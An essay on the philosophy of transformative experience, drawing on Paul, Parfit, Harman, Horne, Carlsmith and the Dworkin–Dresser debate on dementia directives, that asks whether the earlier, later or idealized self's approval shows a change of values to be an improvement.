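# Transformative experience and whose endorsement validates a change of values

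## What a transformative experience is, and why it raises the question of whose judgement counts

A transformative experience teaches a person something she could not have known without it and changes what she fundamentally cares about. L.A. Paul, a philosopher at Yale, gave the term this meaning in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. Common examples are having a first child, emigrating, going to war and converting to a religion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* traces parts of the idea to David Lewis's work on what experience teaches, and to a 2006 paper in which Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that ordinary standards of rationality don't apply to big decisions because those decisions change the person who makes them.

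Much of the debate since then concerns whether anyone can rationally choose to have an experience like this. But the same cases also raise a question about judgement afterwards. Suppose a person has had the experience and thinks well of what she has become. She is judging by values the experience gave her, and her earlier self would have used different ones. Whose verdict, if anyone's, shows that the change was for the better?

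### Two kinds of transformation

Paul defines two kinds of transformation in passages of her book quoted by Friedman (2015) in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*. A person has an epistemic transformation when a new kind of experience teaches her "something she could not have learned without having that kind of experience". An experience is personally transformative when it substantially changes a person's point of view, "substantially revising your core preferences or revising how you experience being yourself". In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, Paul (2019) reserves the term "transformative experience" for experiences that do both.

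The epistemic half relies on a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, knows every scientific fact about colour vision. When she walks out and sees something red, she still seems to learn what seeing red is like. *The Transformative Experience*, a talk by Paul (2014), applies the point to choosing a fruit for breakfast. Someone who has never eaten durian, which some people find repulsive and others adore, cannot choose between durian and pineapple by asking which taste she prefers. But the choice matters little, because she will care about the same things afterwards whether or not she likes the fruit.

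In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her book, Paul asks you to imagine that you have one chance to become an immortal, elegant creature that must drink blood and avoid the sun. All your friends, who used to be much like you, have already done it. They love their new lives and tell you that a mere human can't understand. Paul thinks it is suspect to rely on their enthusiasm alone, because they now have the preferences of vampires. In the later summary, she adds that the bite itself may have distorted what they want.

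Her real-life example is becoming a parent. She assumes that you are physically able to have a child, have enough money, and have a willing partner, so the only question left is whether you want the life. She thinks much of what that life is like depends on your attachment to one particular child, which you can't have until the child exists. The attachment then changes your priorities, often so much that you care about the child more than about yourself.

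Several philosophers think Paul overstates how little people can know beforehand about what such an experience will be like. Elizabeth Harman points out that someone who helped to bring up a much younger sibling has some evidence of what being a parent is like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul replies that having a first child may not be transformative for such a person, because the relevant transformation came earlier. Whether an experience is transformative then depends on the person, which seems right, but it also means that nobody can tell from the type of event alone whether it will transform a given individual.

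All of this can be true even if the person after the experience is literally the same person as before. Crone (2020), in *Personal identity, transformative experiences, and the future self*, separates "identity" in the sense of a core personality, which an experience can change, from "identity" in the sense of being numerically the same person. Paul grants that, strictly speaking, you remain the same person. "Earlier self" and "later self" are shorthand for one human being before and after a change of values.

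### Where expected-value reasoning breaks

Decision theory offers a standard method for careful choice. List the acts open to you. For each act, list the ways the world might turn out, estimate how likely each of them is if you do the act, and put a number (a "utility") on how good the result would be by your lights. Multiply, add up, and take the act with the highest total. In the notation of Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, lightly simplified:

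EU(A) = Σ p(S if A) × u(A and S)

Here A is an act, S runs over the possible states of the world, p is a probability and u is the utility. A bet with even chances of winning 105 dollars or losing 100 has an expected value of 0.5 × 105 − 0.5 × 100 = 2.5 dollars, so a person who wants to maximize expected money should take it. The formula contains a single function u, which is easy to overlook in this case because the bettor wants money about as much after the match as she did before.

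Before an epistemically transformative experience, the chooser has no access to one of the values of u. Pettigrew's example is a bet on a coin flip that wins a slice of toast with Vegemite on heads and loses a pound on tails. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite knows the value to her of losing a pound and of refusing the bet, but cannot know the value of heads. In *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, Sebo and Paul make the stronger claim that the value of an outcome like parenthood is undefined for the chooser, so she faces ignorance rather than mere uncertainty.

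Pettigrew's repair is to treat your own unknown utility as one more unknown fact about the world and gather evidence on it. If 70% of a large random sample from your population put a high value on being a parent and 30% a low one, then, absent other evidence, you can be 70% confident that you will put a high value on it too. Paul objects that a choice resting on other people's reports isn't authentically yours. Pettigrew replies that you consult the reports to find out about yourself, and would drop them if you learned that the respondents differed drastically from you in everything else. Friedman adds that the requirement to imagine outcomes vividly comes from Paul, not from decision theory. Paul also accepts that people can rationally prefer not to be mauled by a shark without having experienced it.

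These replies have force. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa likewise argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) that our partial knowledge of a new experience, drawn from its resemblance to familiar ones, is often enough to estimate how desirable it would be. If they are right, we can estimate the missing number in the ordinary way, though perhaps poorly.

None of this solves the problem that personal transformation raises. To isolate that problem, Pettigrew describes a choice about adoption that involves no uncertainty. A woman knows that adopting means more time with family and less with friends. She now values time with friends more, and she knows that this will reverse if she adopts but not otherwise. The formula still can't tell her what to do, because it requires one function u and she has two. More research won't help, because she already knows all the relevant facts. Asking which values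 she would like to have doesn't help either, because she now prefers to value friends above family, and Pettigrew expects that preference to reverse too if she adopts.

Paul's 2014 talk sharpens the same conflict. Imagine a happily child-free person who doesn't want children, and suppose all the research shows that becoming a parent would make her rate parenthood far above her present life. If she should maximize utility as her future self will measure it, she should become a parent, even though that means replacing her present self. If she should instead respect her current preferences, she should ignore the research. In her book, Paul advises choosing by asking whether one wants to discover who one will become. That may be good advice on how to choose, but someone can want that discovery, make it, and still have changed for the worse.

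### Corrections and changes of value

Some changes of mind raise no such puzzle. In an example from Bernard Williams, a man who wants a gin and tonic picks up a bottle of petrol that he takes for gin. Once he learns that it is petrol, he no longer wants to drink from it, though he still wants gin. This is a correction, because it changes a preference by removing a mistake of fact or reasoning. His two judgements about the bottle conflict, but the first was wrong by his own standards, which settles the conflict.

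A value change alters what a person wants for its own sake. The woman who adopts and comes to prefer evenings with her family hasn't found out that her friends were petrol. She knew beforehand how both sorts of evening would go. Each of her judgements is correct as a report of what mattered to her at the time, and the two conflict without any error of fact or reasoning on either side. (One set of values might still be better than the other. That would take an argument about values, and pointing at the label on the bottle won't supply it.)

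In real cases, a change of values is hard to distinguish from a correction. In Paul's own account, the personal change typically results from the epistemic one. A new parent, for example, learns what parenthood is like, and what she learns reshapes her preferences, which sounds much like a correction. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists it as an unsettled empirical question whether the learning has to come first or both changes can happen at the same time.

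One test for the difference is to give the earlier self the missing fact and see whether she changes her mind. This takes a second in the petrol case. If Paul is right, nobody can run the test for parenthood, because the earlier self can learn the fact only by having the experience, which may also change her values. Sebo and Paul describe someone who wants to do as much good as possible and considers a career in finance so that she can give the money away. She wonders whether she would lose that commitment, and whether losing it would mean that she had heard better arguments or that she was rationalizing the self-interest of the people around her. After the change, she may well believe that she had heard better arguments even if she was rationalizing.

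### One case in numbers, and four patterns of approval

Put invented numbers on the child-free person. Each row gives one self's valuation of both lives.

| | Staying as she is | Changing |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier self | 10 | 4 |
| Later self | 2 | 9 |

Staying wins by 6 points on the earlier self's values, and changing wins by 7 on the later self's. Comparing these margins directly assumes that a point is worth the same in both rows, and nothing in the table guarantees that.

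The later self in the bottom row also exists only if the change takes place. If it doesn't, the person goes on valuing her life at 10, and if it does, she values her new life at 9. She will therefore be satisfied with whichever life she gets, and we can predict this without knowing whether the change was good. A change of values is self-ratifying when the resulting self approves of it because of the values it produced. A large part of the dispute is about whether such approval can count for anything.

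The table shows only one of the ways in which two selves can line up. Say that the earlier self approves if she would accept the change knowing how she will turn out, and that the later self approves if she accepts it looking back. Then there are four patterns:

- Both approve. A student goes to university hoping that it will change what she cares about. It does, and she is glad.
- Only the earlier self approves. A young lawyer wants the profession to make her ambitious and single-minded. Twenty years on she is both, and wishes she could still care about something else.
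- Only the later self approves. The idealist who went into finance loses her commitment to giving, just as she had feared, and lives contentedly on her salary. The numerical case belongs here too.
- Neither approves. A conscript dreads that war will harden him. It does, and he hates what he has become.

Chang (2015) opens a paper on transformative choice with a joke that fits the second pattern. An angel offers the chair of a philosophy department a choice of wisdom, truth or ten million dollars. She chooses wisdom, is visibly transformed, and sits staring at the table until a colleague urges her to speak. "I should have taken the money," she says. Part of the joke is that she is now the wisest person in the room, so her regret might be an expert opinion.

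In the second and third patterns, someone has to decide which self to believe. Even in the first and fourth, where the two selves agree, their agreement may not settle the matter. For example, a person can long to join a cult, join it, and be happy there for life. The question also arises for people who did not choose to change. *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Franklin-Hall, 2024) discusses dementia, which can weaken a person's attachment to things that used to matter to her. Her carers must then decide whether to follow the values she had or the perspective she has now.

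### Idealized values, and the candidate answers

When two judges disagree and each has a stake in the verdict, an obvious move is to look for a third who is better placed. One candidate is an idealized self, a hypothetical version of the person who is better informed, reasons better or has reflected for longer. The person's idealized values are those this self would hold, or would want the actual person to hold. Some philosophers define what is good for a person in this way, a view known as ideal adviser theory. Some writers on AI have proposed a related idea, extrapolated volition, in which an AI system would serve what people would want after specified improvements in their knowledge, thought and character. The method works for the man with the bottle, since his informed self knows about the petrol. For parenthood, war or faith, full information would have to include what these are like.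 If only experience teaches that, the idealized self must have lived through them or something equivalent, and these are the very experiences that change values. Reflection may also change values, without any dramatic event. The Stanford Encyclopedia's candidates for transformative experience include religious conversion and university education, which both work largely through what people come to believe. The idealized self could therefore stand to the actual person roughly as the vampires stand to their human friend, so putting it in the bottom row of the table leaves the same conflict.

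Philosophers have given five main answers to the question of whose judgement counts. The first is the earlier self's, since she makes the decision and has only her current values to make it with. The second is the later self's, since she knows the new life from the inside and remembers the old one. The third is that of a fully informed self, who can overrule them both. The fourth, which Pettigrew proposes, is that every self's judgement counts and has some weight. The fifth is that no self's approval settles whether the new values are an improvement, because that depends on something else, such as how the change came about or what is in fact worth caring about.

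## The view that the earlier self decides

The earlier self has to choose using her present values, even if she expects to care about other things later. She also has to use them to decide how much that expectation matters. On the view that the earlier self decides, she is entitled to rely on them for both. If a change would make her worse by the standards she now holds, she has good reason to refuse it, however happy she would be afterwards.

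Suppose someone offers a pacifist a pill that would make him want to kill people. After taking it, he would enjoy killing and be grateful to whoever gave him the pill. He refuses, and almost everyone thinks he is right. Telling him how pleased he would be gives him no reason to reconsider, because he is afraid of becoming someone who is pleased by killing.

The pacifist's gratitude would show only that the pill had worked, because the pill guarantees his approval whether or not the change is good. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose you think a change of values has a 50% chance of being good. If 90% of people who change for the better approve afterwards, and 60% of people who change for the worse also approve, then a person's approval should raise your confidence to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 60%. If everyone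 approves either way, as with the pill, your confidence should stay at 50%.

The same reasoning is a problem for the earlier self. A contented murderer offered a pill that would make him a pacifist will refuse it too, because he wants to go on killing. People with settled values tend to turn down pills that would replace them, so a refusal beforehand is about as uninformative as gratitude afterwards. Defenders of the earlier self's authority therefore have to base it on her position as the person deciding, since her verdict is no better as evidence of what is good.

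### Why present values come first

Parfit (1984) makes that case in *Reasons and Persons*, using an example from Thomas Nagel. A young man values sex, spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions. He believes that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. He could treat both sets of values as tastes and keep the path to respectability open. Or he could be so sure his future values are worthless that he gives them no weight.

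Parfit argues against the theory that a rational person gives equal weight to all her present and future desires. On that theory, the young man shouldn't sign a radical petition if it would embarrass his conservative middle-aged self too much. He may discount the embarrassment because he might not change, but not because he finds those later values contemptible. Parfit thinks this is irrational and perhaps even logically impossible, because it requires the man to give the same weight to what he thinks justified and what he thinks worthless. He compares values with beliefs: I can't honestly say that something is true but that I don't now believe it, though I can say that it is true and that I may one day stop believing it. Likewise, I can foresee losing my ideals without being able to regard their replacements as equally good.

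This argument applies only to desires that rest on a judgement about what is worth wanting. Parfit most wanted to be a poet between the ages of 7 and 24. He then lost the desire without deciding that poetry mattered any less, so his earlier and later selves did not disagree about value. The woman who expects adoption to make her prefer family to friends may be in the same position. If she thinks both are worthwhile and merely expects to like one more, Parfit's argument gives her present preference no special standing.

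If I expect to become wiser, it seems that I should trust my future values more than my present ones. Parfit replies that if I can predict a particular change of mind, and believe that the new view will be better justified, I have in effect changed my mind already. If I expect my judgment to get worse, I should side with my present values. Parfit mentions poets who make worse and worse choices in successive editions of their *Selected Poems*. In both cases, I act on what I now think is justified.

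A sceptic could still ask why I should assume that my present values are more likely to be right than my later ones. Parfit sees some force in this objection, but he points out that it also applies to other people's values. If modesty is a reason for me to give weight to my future values because they may be right, it is also a reason to give weight to the values of everyone else who is as likely to be right. Modesty therefore gives no special support to the values of my later self.

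### The young Russian

Parfit's best-known case concerns what an earlier self may do to protect its values. A young Russian socialist of the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years, and he intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her. "I regard my ideals as essential to me," he tells her. If he loses them, he wants her to think that he has ceased to exist, and to regard the man who asks for the land as his corrupted later self.

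In middle age he does ask. His wife might well feel that giving in would betray the young man she married.

Promises like this are easy to understand when the person's later judgement is impaired. If I make you promise not to give me cigarettes, you can ignore my begging, because I am begging out of addiction. But the Russian is in sound mind, and most people believe that someone in sound mind can always release others from promises made to him. Parfit gives the example of a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary. If he then orders a retreat, the troops should retreat. The wife can think herself still bound only if the man she promised is, in some sense, not the man now asking. Parfit thinks she can sensibly believe this, because in his view what matters in a person's survival is a set of psychological connections (memories, intentions,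 traits of character) that can weaken over a lifetime. When they have weakened enough, we may speak of a new self.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, finds a serious problem with this view. The middle-aged man cannot release his wife from her promise, because only the self who received it can do that. But on the same account of persons, nobody can bind a different self by a promise, and the young man is signing away an inheritance that will belong to someone else. Beck adds that the wife will also have changed over those twenty years, so she may no longer be bound either. If her husband's change really is like a death, her marriage vows have lapsed and she is his widow, so the document no longer gives her the power to revoke anything.

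Parfit's and Beck's points together create a dilemma for the view that the earlier self decides. If the young and the middle-aged Russian are one person, he can release his wife from her obligation, and if they are two, the young one had no right to give away the other's land. Beck allows for cases in between, because the husband keeps many of his memories and traits. But then the wife's obligation and his power to release her from it both hold to some degree, and Beck says no one can say whether they cancel out.

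None of this affects the pacifist, who is deciding whether to change and does not need anyone to promise anything. The earlier self has a much stronger claim to refuse a change than to control the person who exists after it.

### Choosing among ideal selves

The Russian distrusts the man he will become, but someone might instead distrust the person she is now and want her idealized self to guide her. Idealizing subjectivists think that a person's reasons depend on what her idealized self would want. Horne (2022) argues in *Too many cooks* that the actual self must still have final authority, although idealizing subjectivism seems to take it away from her.

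Horne starts by asking how many ideal selves a person has. Full information removes options, such as drinking petrol mistaken for gin, but it also adds them. Someone who has never heard of kiwi fruit may have a reason to try it, because she would love it if she did. The same is true of whole lives. Horne imagines a woman he calls Greenie, who wants health, friendship and interesting work, and very strongly wants to protect the environment. Full information might lead her to a good life as a conservationist, a marine biologist, a climate scientist or a green-technology banker. It might also lead her to blow up coal-fired power stations, a life in which she would find loyal friends, intellectual challenge and an overwhelming sense of purpose.

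If one ideal self could consider all these lives and liked them equally, Greenie would still not know which to choose. If no single self could consider them all, a problem David Sobel and Connie Rosati have raised, then Greenie has several ideal selves who disagree. The bomber's violence horrifies the conservationist, whose comfort disgusts the bomber.

Horne rejects breaking the tie by following whichever ideal self keeps the most of Greenie's present values. "The most" could mean the greatest number of values, the strongest or the longest-held, and several ideal selves might tie on any of these measures. More importantly, we idealize because people are often wrong about what they want, so he doesn't see why resemblance to the uncorrected starting point should give an ideal self more authority. He also denies that the nearest ideal self is more truly Greenie than the others, since each is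 Greenie with full information and no errors of reasoning. Parfit's view gives some grounds for resisting that last point, because if the connections that matter between selves come in degrees, a nearer ideal self could matter more to her than a distant one.

Another way to break the tie is to let the ideal selves vote. Suppose Greenie has seven of them, who rank three careers as follows.

| Number of ideal selves | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
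|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Sabotage | Climate science | Marine biology |
| 2 | Marine biology | Climate science | Sabotage |
| 2 | Climate science | Marine biology | Sabotage |

If each casts one vote, sabotage wins with three. But four of the seven rank it last, so it would lose a head-to-head vote against either other career. The Borda count uses the whole ranking, giving two points for a first choice and one for a second. Under this rule, climate science wins with 9 points, against 6 for each of the others. Horne suspects that a vote would often favour moderate options like this one, and he is fairly confident that some voting rule could deal with the ties and paradoxes.

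He objects to the vote for a different reason. Subjectivism attracted people because it ties a person's reasons to things that can move her. But Greenie could never work out the result of such a vote. Even if someone told her the result, it might not move her, because the ideal selves could have backed the winner on grounds that contradict each other.

So Horne proposes what he calls the trusteeship solution. You should do what your ideal self would want you to do, where that self is the one you would choose to become if you were aware of all your possible ideal selves. That self acts as your trustee. It governs your life in your interest rather than according to your present wishes, many of which it will have given up. You also can't change trustees freely. If Greenie commits herself to climate science and then starts living like the banker, she may be making a mistake, because her ideal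 selves are now idealizations of a woman who has already made and invested in that commitment.

Unlike the rule of closeness, this view lets Greenie pick a distant self. Horne imagines her looking at the eco-terrorist and realizing, with a rush, that this is what she has been looking for. He thinks people already reason roughly this way when they adopt a role model, or turn down a high-powered job because of the person they would have to become to succeed in it.

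Horne accepts that nobody could really be aware of all her ideal selves, and that his solution works only if Greenie would respond to hers in a determinate way if she were aware of them. It isn't clear why she would. She might choose differently depending on which life she looked at first, or on her mood that day. An imagined Greenie who had surveyed every life open to her would also know a great deal that the actual Greenie doesn't, so one could doubt whether the actual self is still the one choosing.

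### Authority that has to be granted

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith took a more radical position, arguing that no idealized self has any authority over you until you grant it. His argument depends on who chooses the process of idealization. You might read every book, live through every experience, or debate a thousand copies of yourself, and the order in which you did these things might change the values you ended up with. Something would have to single out one process as the right one, and Carlsmith considers three candidates.

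The right process for changing your values might simply be the one that gives you full information. But a being with full information would need an enormous mind, and it might want things you can't understand. It might urge you to give up a world of happy puppies for an intricate arrangement of light and tiny mirrors, and be unable to explain why that would be better. You would have to decide whether it had seen something precious or gone wrong. Information also doesn't resolve conflicts between values. If you can't work out what to want for its own sake from the facts you have now, it is hard to see how more facts would help.

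Your present attitudes might instead determine which process of reflection is right, so that the right process is whichever one you now favour. But you may be as torn about processes as you are about everything else. This view also implies that you could never be wrong about which process to use, and that seems false. If you learned that your favourite process would strip you of something you love, you might reasonably conclude that the process is flawed.

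The remaining candidate is the attitudes of your idealized self, but this is circular, because you need a process of idealization to find out what those attitudes are. You could require only that the person a process produces approve of it, but brainwashing can pass that test. The procedure meant to protect against self-ratifying changes would then have the same problem.

Carlsmith concludes that idealized selves are advisers, and that you should often listen to them. Hardly any plausible idealized version of you would favour torturing cats, so you can be confident on that point without knowing which version is best. But how far to follow them is up to you. A friend of his was distressed by the thought that his idealized self might be a villain, and Carlsmith thought the friend could simply reject the villain's values.

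If Carlsmith is right, Horne's solution also has a problem. Greenie would choose the climate scientist in some impossible situation, but this is one more fact about her, and she can still ask what to make of it. Carlsmith's own view has a different problem. He thinks that some of these choices create a standard instead of trying to meet one, and that in a sense they can't be mistaken, though he says he hasn't worked this out. But people who face such choices worry about getting them wrong, and his view makes it hard to explain what they are worried about.

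### Ignorance, moral progress and unreliable choosers

The earlier self has never lived the life she is turning down. Paul distinguishes imagining yourself, as you are now, in a possible future from taking up the point of view of the person you would be there, with that person's preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks people can't do the second across a large change. The entry also describes Nomy Arpaly's argument that people overrate their imaginations and so dismiss testimony that would have helped them. For instance, a depressed person's family may not believe what she tells them about her condition.

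How much the earlier self's ignorance matters depends on why they refuse the change. A pacifist who refuses to become someone who enjoys murder is concerned for the people he might kill, so he doesn't need to know what enjoying murder is like. Other refusals rest on a prediction about the new life. If a child-free woman turns down parenthood because she expects to be bored, her ignorance weakens her reason for refusing, and she should listen to people who have had children.

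Rebecca Chan has a bolder reply, which the encyclopedia entry also reports. Pascal argued that an unbeliever should try to acquire faith, because believers may gain infinite happiness. Chan answers that faith would transform the unbeliever so much that the happiness wouldn't benefit the person now deciding, at least in the sense relevant to self-interest. If so, knowing more about the later self's joys wouldn't move the earlier self, and her ignorance of them would do no harm. But this argument seems to rule out too much. The young Russian would surely be afraid for himself if he learned that someone would torture him in his cynical middle age, and it would be odd if a transformed self's pains could matter to him now but its joys couldn't.

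A different worry is that the earlier self may reject a change for the better. A man who grew up believing that women shouldn't vote might change his mind after working alongside women for years, though his younger self would have refused a pill with that effect. In a reversal of Parfit's case, a young aristocrat makes his wife promise never to let him give his land to the peasants, and in middle age he comes to pity them. Few readers will want her to keep the promise. This suggests that some of the sympathy for the original Russian comes from thinking that his ideals were good, and has little to do with his having held them first.

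Defenders of the earlier self can accept much of this. Many changes that people count as progress are partly corrections. If the man thought women were incapable of political judgement, he was wrong about a fact, and if he also believed that the law should treat capable adults alike, his own principles implied that it should treat women the same as men. Parfit's point about growing wiser also helps them, since someone who believes that wider experience improves moral judgement already has a reason to seek it.

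The hard cases for this view are people whose values are consistent and whose facts are right, but who would still refuse to become better. A defender may correctly point out that whoever calls a change progress is using her current values, so the critic is doing what the view recommends. But this doesn't help much, because a reformed man ranks his present self above his former one, and his former self would have reversed the order. If every self has the last word on its own changes, "improvement" just means change towards the values of whoever is judging. The view therefore settles who should choose but provides no way to judge whether the choice was good.

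Philosophers introduced idealization because actual people are ill-informed, weak-willed and inconsistent, which seems to be a reason not to give the earlier self the final say. Horne replies that by the time the earlier self chooses, idealization has left only candidates that are fully informed and coherent, so it can no longer make the kind of mistake that made it unreliable.

This answers the worry about errors of fact and reasoning, but not the worry that she might choose the eco-terrorist because the life looks glamorous. Carlsmith could say that she can't avoid choosing, because deferring to someone wiser is also a choice. That's true, but she could still choose badly, just as a patient who has to choose a doctor can choose a bad one.

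### How far a wish to grow reaches

Letting the earlier self decide still allows her values to change, because they can include a wish to be different. Parfit imagines hypnosis that would rid him of his untidiness, his laziness, his fear of flying, his addiction to nicotine and all his memories of a wretched life. He would be much less connected to the resulting person, but he would still welcome the change because he dislikes the features he would lose.

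Some people who want to change have a particular result in mind. A short-tempered man who wants to become patient approves in advance of becoming patient, and of little else. Others approve of a process. A student may want to read widely, hear the best arguments on all sides and accept whatever values she ends up with. Her approval covers far more, including conclusions she would now find shocking, but it doesn't cover everything. If she left university as a devoted follower of a cult leader, her earlier self would probably say that this wasn't the kind of education she had approved.

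The difficulty is in judging whether the result falls within the wish. The later self will tend to think that it does. The idealist who stopped giving after she went into finance can say that she was following the best arguments, as she had always wanted to. Her earlier self might have disagreed, but can no longer be asked. If the later self may interpret the wish, then in approving the result she is partly approving her own interpretation, and the earlier self's authority has passed to her.

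A cautious person might try to prevent this by changing in small steps and checking each one before she takes the next. That would catch sudden disasters like the pacifist's pill, but it would do less to prevent gradual drift. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes how love transforms people little by little. Someone has coffee with a new acquaintance, then dinner, and decades later finds she has become someone she couldn't have imagined. She may have been happy with every step, but the self who approved the last one was very different from the self who approved the first, and the original self never agreed to the whole change. An open-ended wish to grow can authorize the first steps, but the further she changes, the less that wish helps us judge whether the result is an improvement.

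### Advance directives in dementia

An earlier self can leave medical instructions for a later one in an advance directive, which states what treatment a person would want or refuse if she became unable to decide for herself. In *Whose Preferences?*, Paul discusses a patient called Mrs Black. Before her dementia, Mrs Black preferred not to have life-prolonging treatment if she could no longer recognize her friends and family. Now she can't recognize them, but she is happy and prefers to have the treatment.

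The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended the authority of a person's earlier wishes in his 1993 book *Life's Dominion*. He distinguished experiential interests, such as the enjoyment of food or music, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life as a whole a good one. He discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy with her peanut-butter-and-jelly sandwiches and her painting. He supposed that she had once signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment in that condition. Dworkin thought that doctors should respect the refusal because Margo could still enjoy things but could no longer form a view about her life as a whole. Her only such view was the one she formed while competent, and her life could still go better or worse by that standard.

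Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, sided with the present patient in a reply to Dworkin. She doubted that most people care as much as he supposed about whether their lives form a coherent whole. People who sign directives may also know little about what life with dementia is like, and by the time they could find out, they can no longer revise the document. Above all, the patient has interests now, because she can still feel pleasure, pain and fear. Dresser thought it wrong to let her die of a treatable illness for the sake of convictions that no longer mean anything to her.

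Paul doesn't simply side with either of them. She argues that dementia can be a transformative experience, and that Mrs Black has no higher-order preference, constant across the change, that could settle the conflict. Her earlier and later selves have different preferences, and there is no timeless fact about what she prefers. Paul concludes that families can't treat the directive as a guide to what their relative wants now, and shouldn't blame themselves if they fail to reconcile her two sets of wishes. This undermines the common use of directives as evidence of a patient's current wishes, but it doesn't refute Dworkin. He could grant that Mrs Black now wants the treatment and still deny that this want should prevail over her earlier judgement about her life.

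Dworkin's argument also gives the earlier self less support than it seems to, because it depends on competence. If the order were reversed, and a patient recovered from years of severe cognitive impairment, nobody would let the wishes she had while impaired override her current ones. In ordinary dementia the more competent self happens to come first. Mrs Black is therefore closer to the smoker who begs for cigarettes than to the middle-aged Russian, who understands his old ideals and has rejected them.

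English law draws a similar line. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, an adult with the capacity to decide can refuse a specified treatment in advance. The refusal takes effect only if she lacks that capacity when the treatment is proposed. If it covers life-sustaining treatment, she must put it in writing, sign it before a witness, and state that it applies even if her life is at risk. It no longer binds her doctors if she has done something clearly inconsistent with it, or if there are reasonable grounds for believing that circumstances have arisen which she didn't anticipate and which would have affected her decision. This last condition accommodates Dresser's worry about ignorance. If Mrs Black never imagined that she could be contented with dementia, her doctors might have grounds to treat her. A refusal that expressly covered being contented would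 be harder to set aside.

She can withdraw the refusal at any time while she still has capacity. If the young Russian had signed a refusal of treatment under this law instead of a document about his land, he could have withdrawn it in middle age, whatever his wife had promised.

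## The view that the later self decides

A person who refuses a change in advance is judging a life she hasn't lived. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill held that two pleasures should be compared by asking people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them clearly prefer one, for reasons other than moral duty, that one is more desirable. Mill used this test to argue that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. The fool may disagree, but only Socrates knows both sides of the question.

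Mill's test favours the later self when it is applied to a change of values. A new parent remembers being childless, so she has experienced both lives, as her earlier self had not. If Paul is right that people can learn what parenthood is like only by experiencing it, nobody could have told the earlier self what she was missing. The later self also has to live with the result, perhaps for fifty years.

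The later self may not know the old life well. People whose beliefs differ too much cannot take up each other's perspective, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same can happen between an adult and the child she was, who believed in Santa Claus. A convert may remember spending her Sundays in bed but not why that seemed a good way to spend them.

Mill recognized a similar problem, that some people who have known what he called the higher pleasures sink into the lower ones. He replied that the capacity for nobler feelings is like a tender plant that dies easily if neglected, and he doubted that anyone still equally open to both kinds of pleasure had ever calmly preferred the lower. So a competent judge must still be able to enjoy both. This condition is sensible, but a transformed person may not meet it. If parenthood has changed a woman so much that a free weekend only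 makes her restless, she has lost some of her ability to judge the life she left.

People also change in both directions. Some find religion and others lose it, so both groups have experienced belief and unbelief, and each may prefer where it ended up. When people who have experienced both disagree, Mill would side with the majority. But if most people who change are content afterwards, the majority's preference will largely reflect how many people moved each way.

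### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often appeal to a later self when they make ordinary decisions. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes an evening when she had to choose between working on a paper and going to a film. She realized that if she worked, she would be glad the next day, and concluded that she should work. She thinks this was good reasoning, and asks what principle could support it. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

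1. If I make this choice, I will later prefer to have made it.
2. That preference will be reasonable, and I will be at least as well placed then to know the facts and to judge what is good.
3. If I can foresee a preference like that, I should already have it now.
4. So I should prefer to make this choice, and therefore I should make it.

Harman calls the third premise Reflection for Desires. It resembles a principle about belief that some philosophers accept. If I know that tomorrow, with better evidence, I will reasonably be 80% sure of something, I should be 80% sure of it today, because my future self is in effect an expert. (Strictly, Harman's principle applies only to someone who has already settled on the choice, since otherwise she can't predict that she will have the preference. The argument can then support her decision but can't make it for her.)

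The second premise rules out easy counterexamples. Harman imagines a drug that would lead her to make terrible choices but feel delighted with those choices and with having taken it. Her gladness would be unreasonable, so it gives her no reason to take the drug.

The first premise can be hard to establish before a transformative experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Sarah Moss's argument about relying on other people's reports. Suppose that half of the people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who will decline one can't conclude that she has a 50% chance of finding birth miraculous, and neither can a woman who doesn't know whether she will decline one. Someone about to be transformed may have a trait that puts her in an exceptional group and not know that the trait matters.

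Harman mainly disputes the third premise. She imagines parents whose baby, Stevie, is deaf. A cochlear implant would let him understand speech and grow up in the hearing community. Without it, he will very likely become a happy deaf adult, with strengths, interests and friendships that his deafness has shaped. His parents know deaf adults who don't wish they had been cured, and whose parents don't wish it either. Harman thinks Stevie's parents should choose the implant, even though they can predict from this that if they refuse it, they will love the man he becomes and be glad of their choice.

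Harman rejects the objection that the parents' later gladness would be a mistake because love has clouded their judgement. They could admit that things would have gone better for everyone if Stevie had been able to hear, and still reasonably prefer the son they have to the very different man he would have been. She thinks this preference is reasonable later, when they have it, but would be unreasonable while Stevie is a baby. What it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom you love, and the parents of a baby don't yet love the deaf adult he may become. Preferences don't always aim at what is best, whereas beliefs always aim at the truth, so a better-informed future believer is an expert on the same question.

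Many deaf people would reject Harman's assumption that it is worse to be deaf than to hear. She grants that the assumption is controversial, but to refute the principle she needs only the weaker claim that the parents aren't required to prefer refusing the implant. She also has a less disputed case, in which a fourteen-year-old is thinking of conceiving a child. If she does, she will love the child and reasonably be glad that he exists. An ordinary fourteen-year-old can see that it would still be a bad decision.

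### Gladness about the outcome and gladness from attachment

Harman will be glad she worked on the paper because working really is the better choice, which is also why she should do it. Her gladness is therefore evidence about what to do, though other facts could defeat it. Stevie's parents will be glad because they love the person he has become, but they would come to love him whether or not they had chosen well. As with the pacifist's pill, their gladness is no evidence that they chose well.

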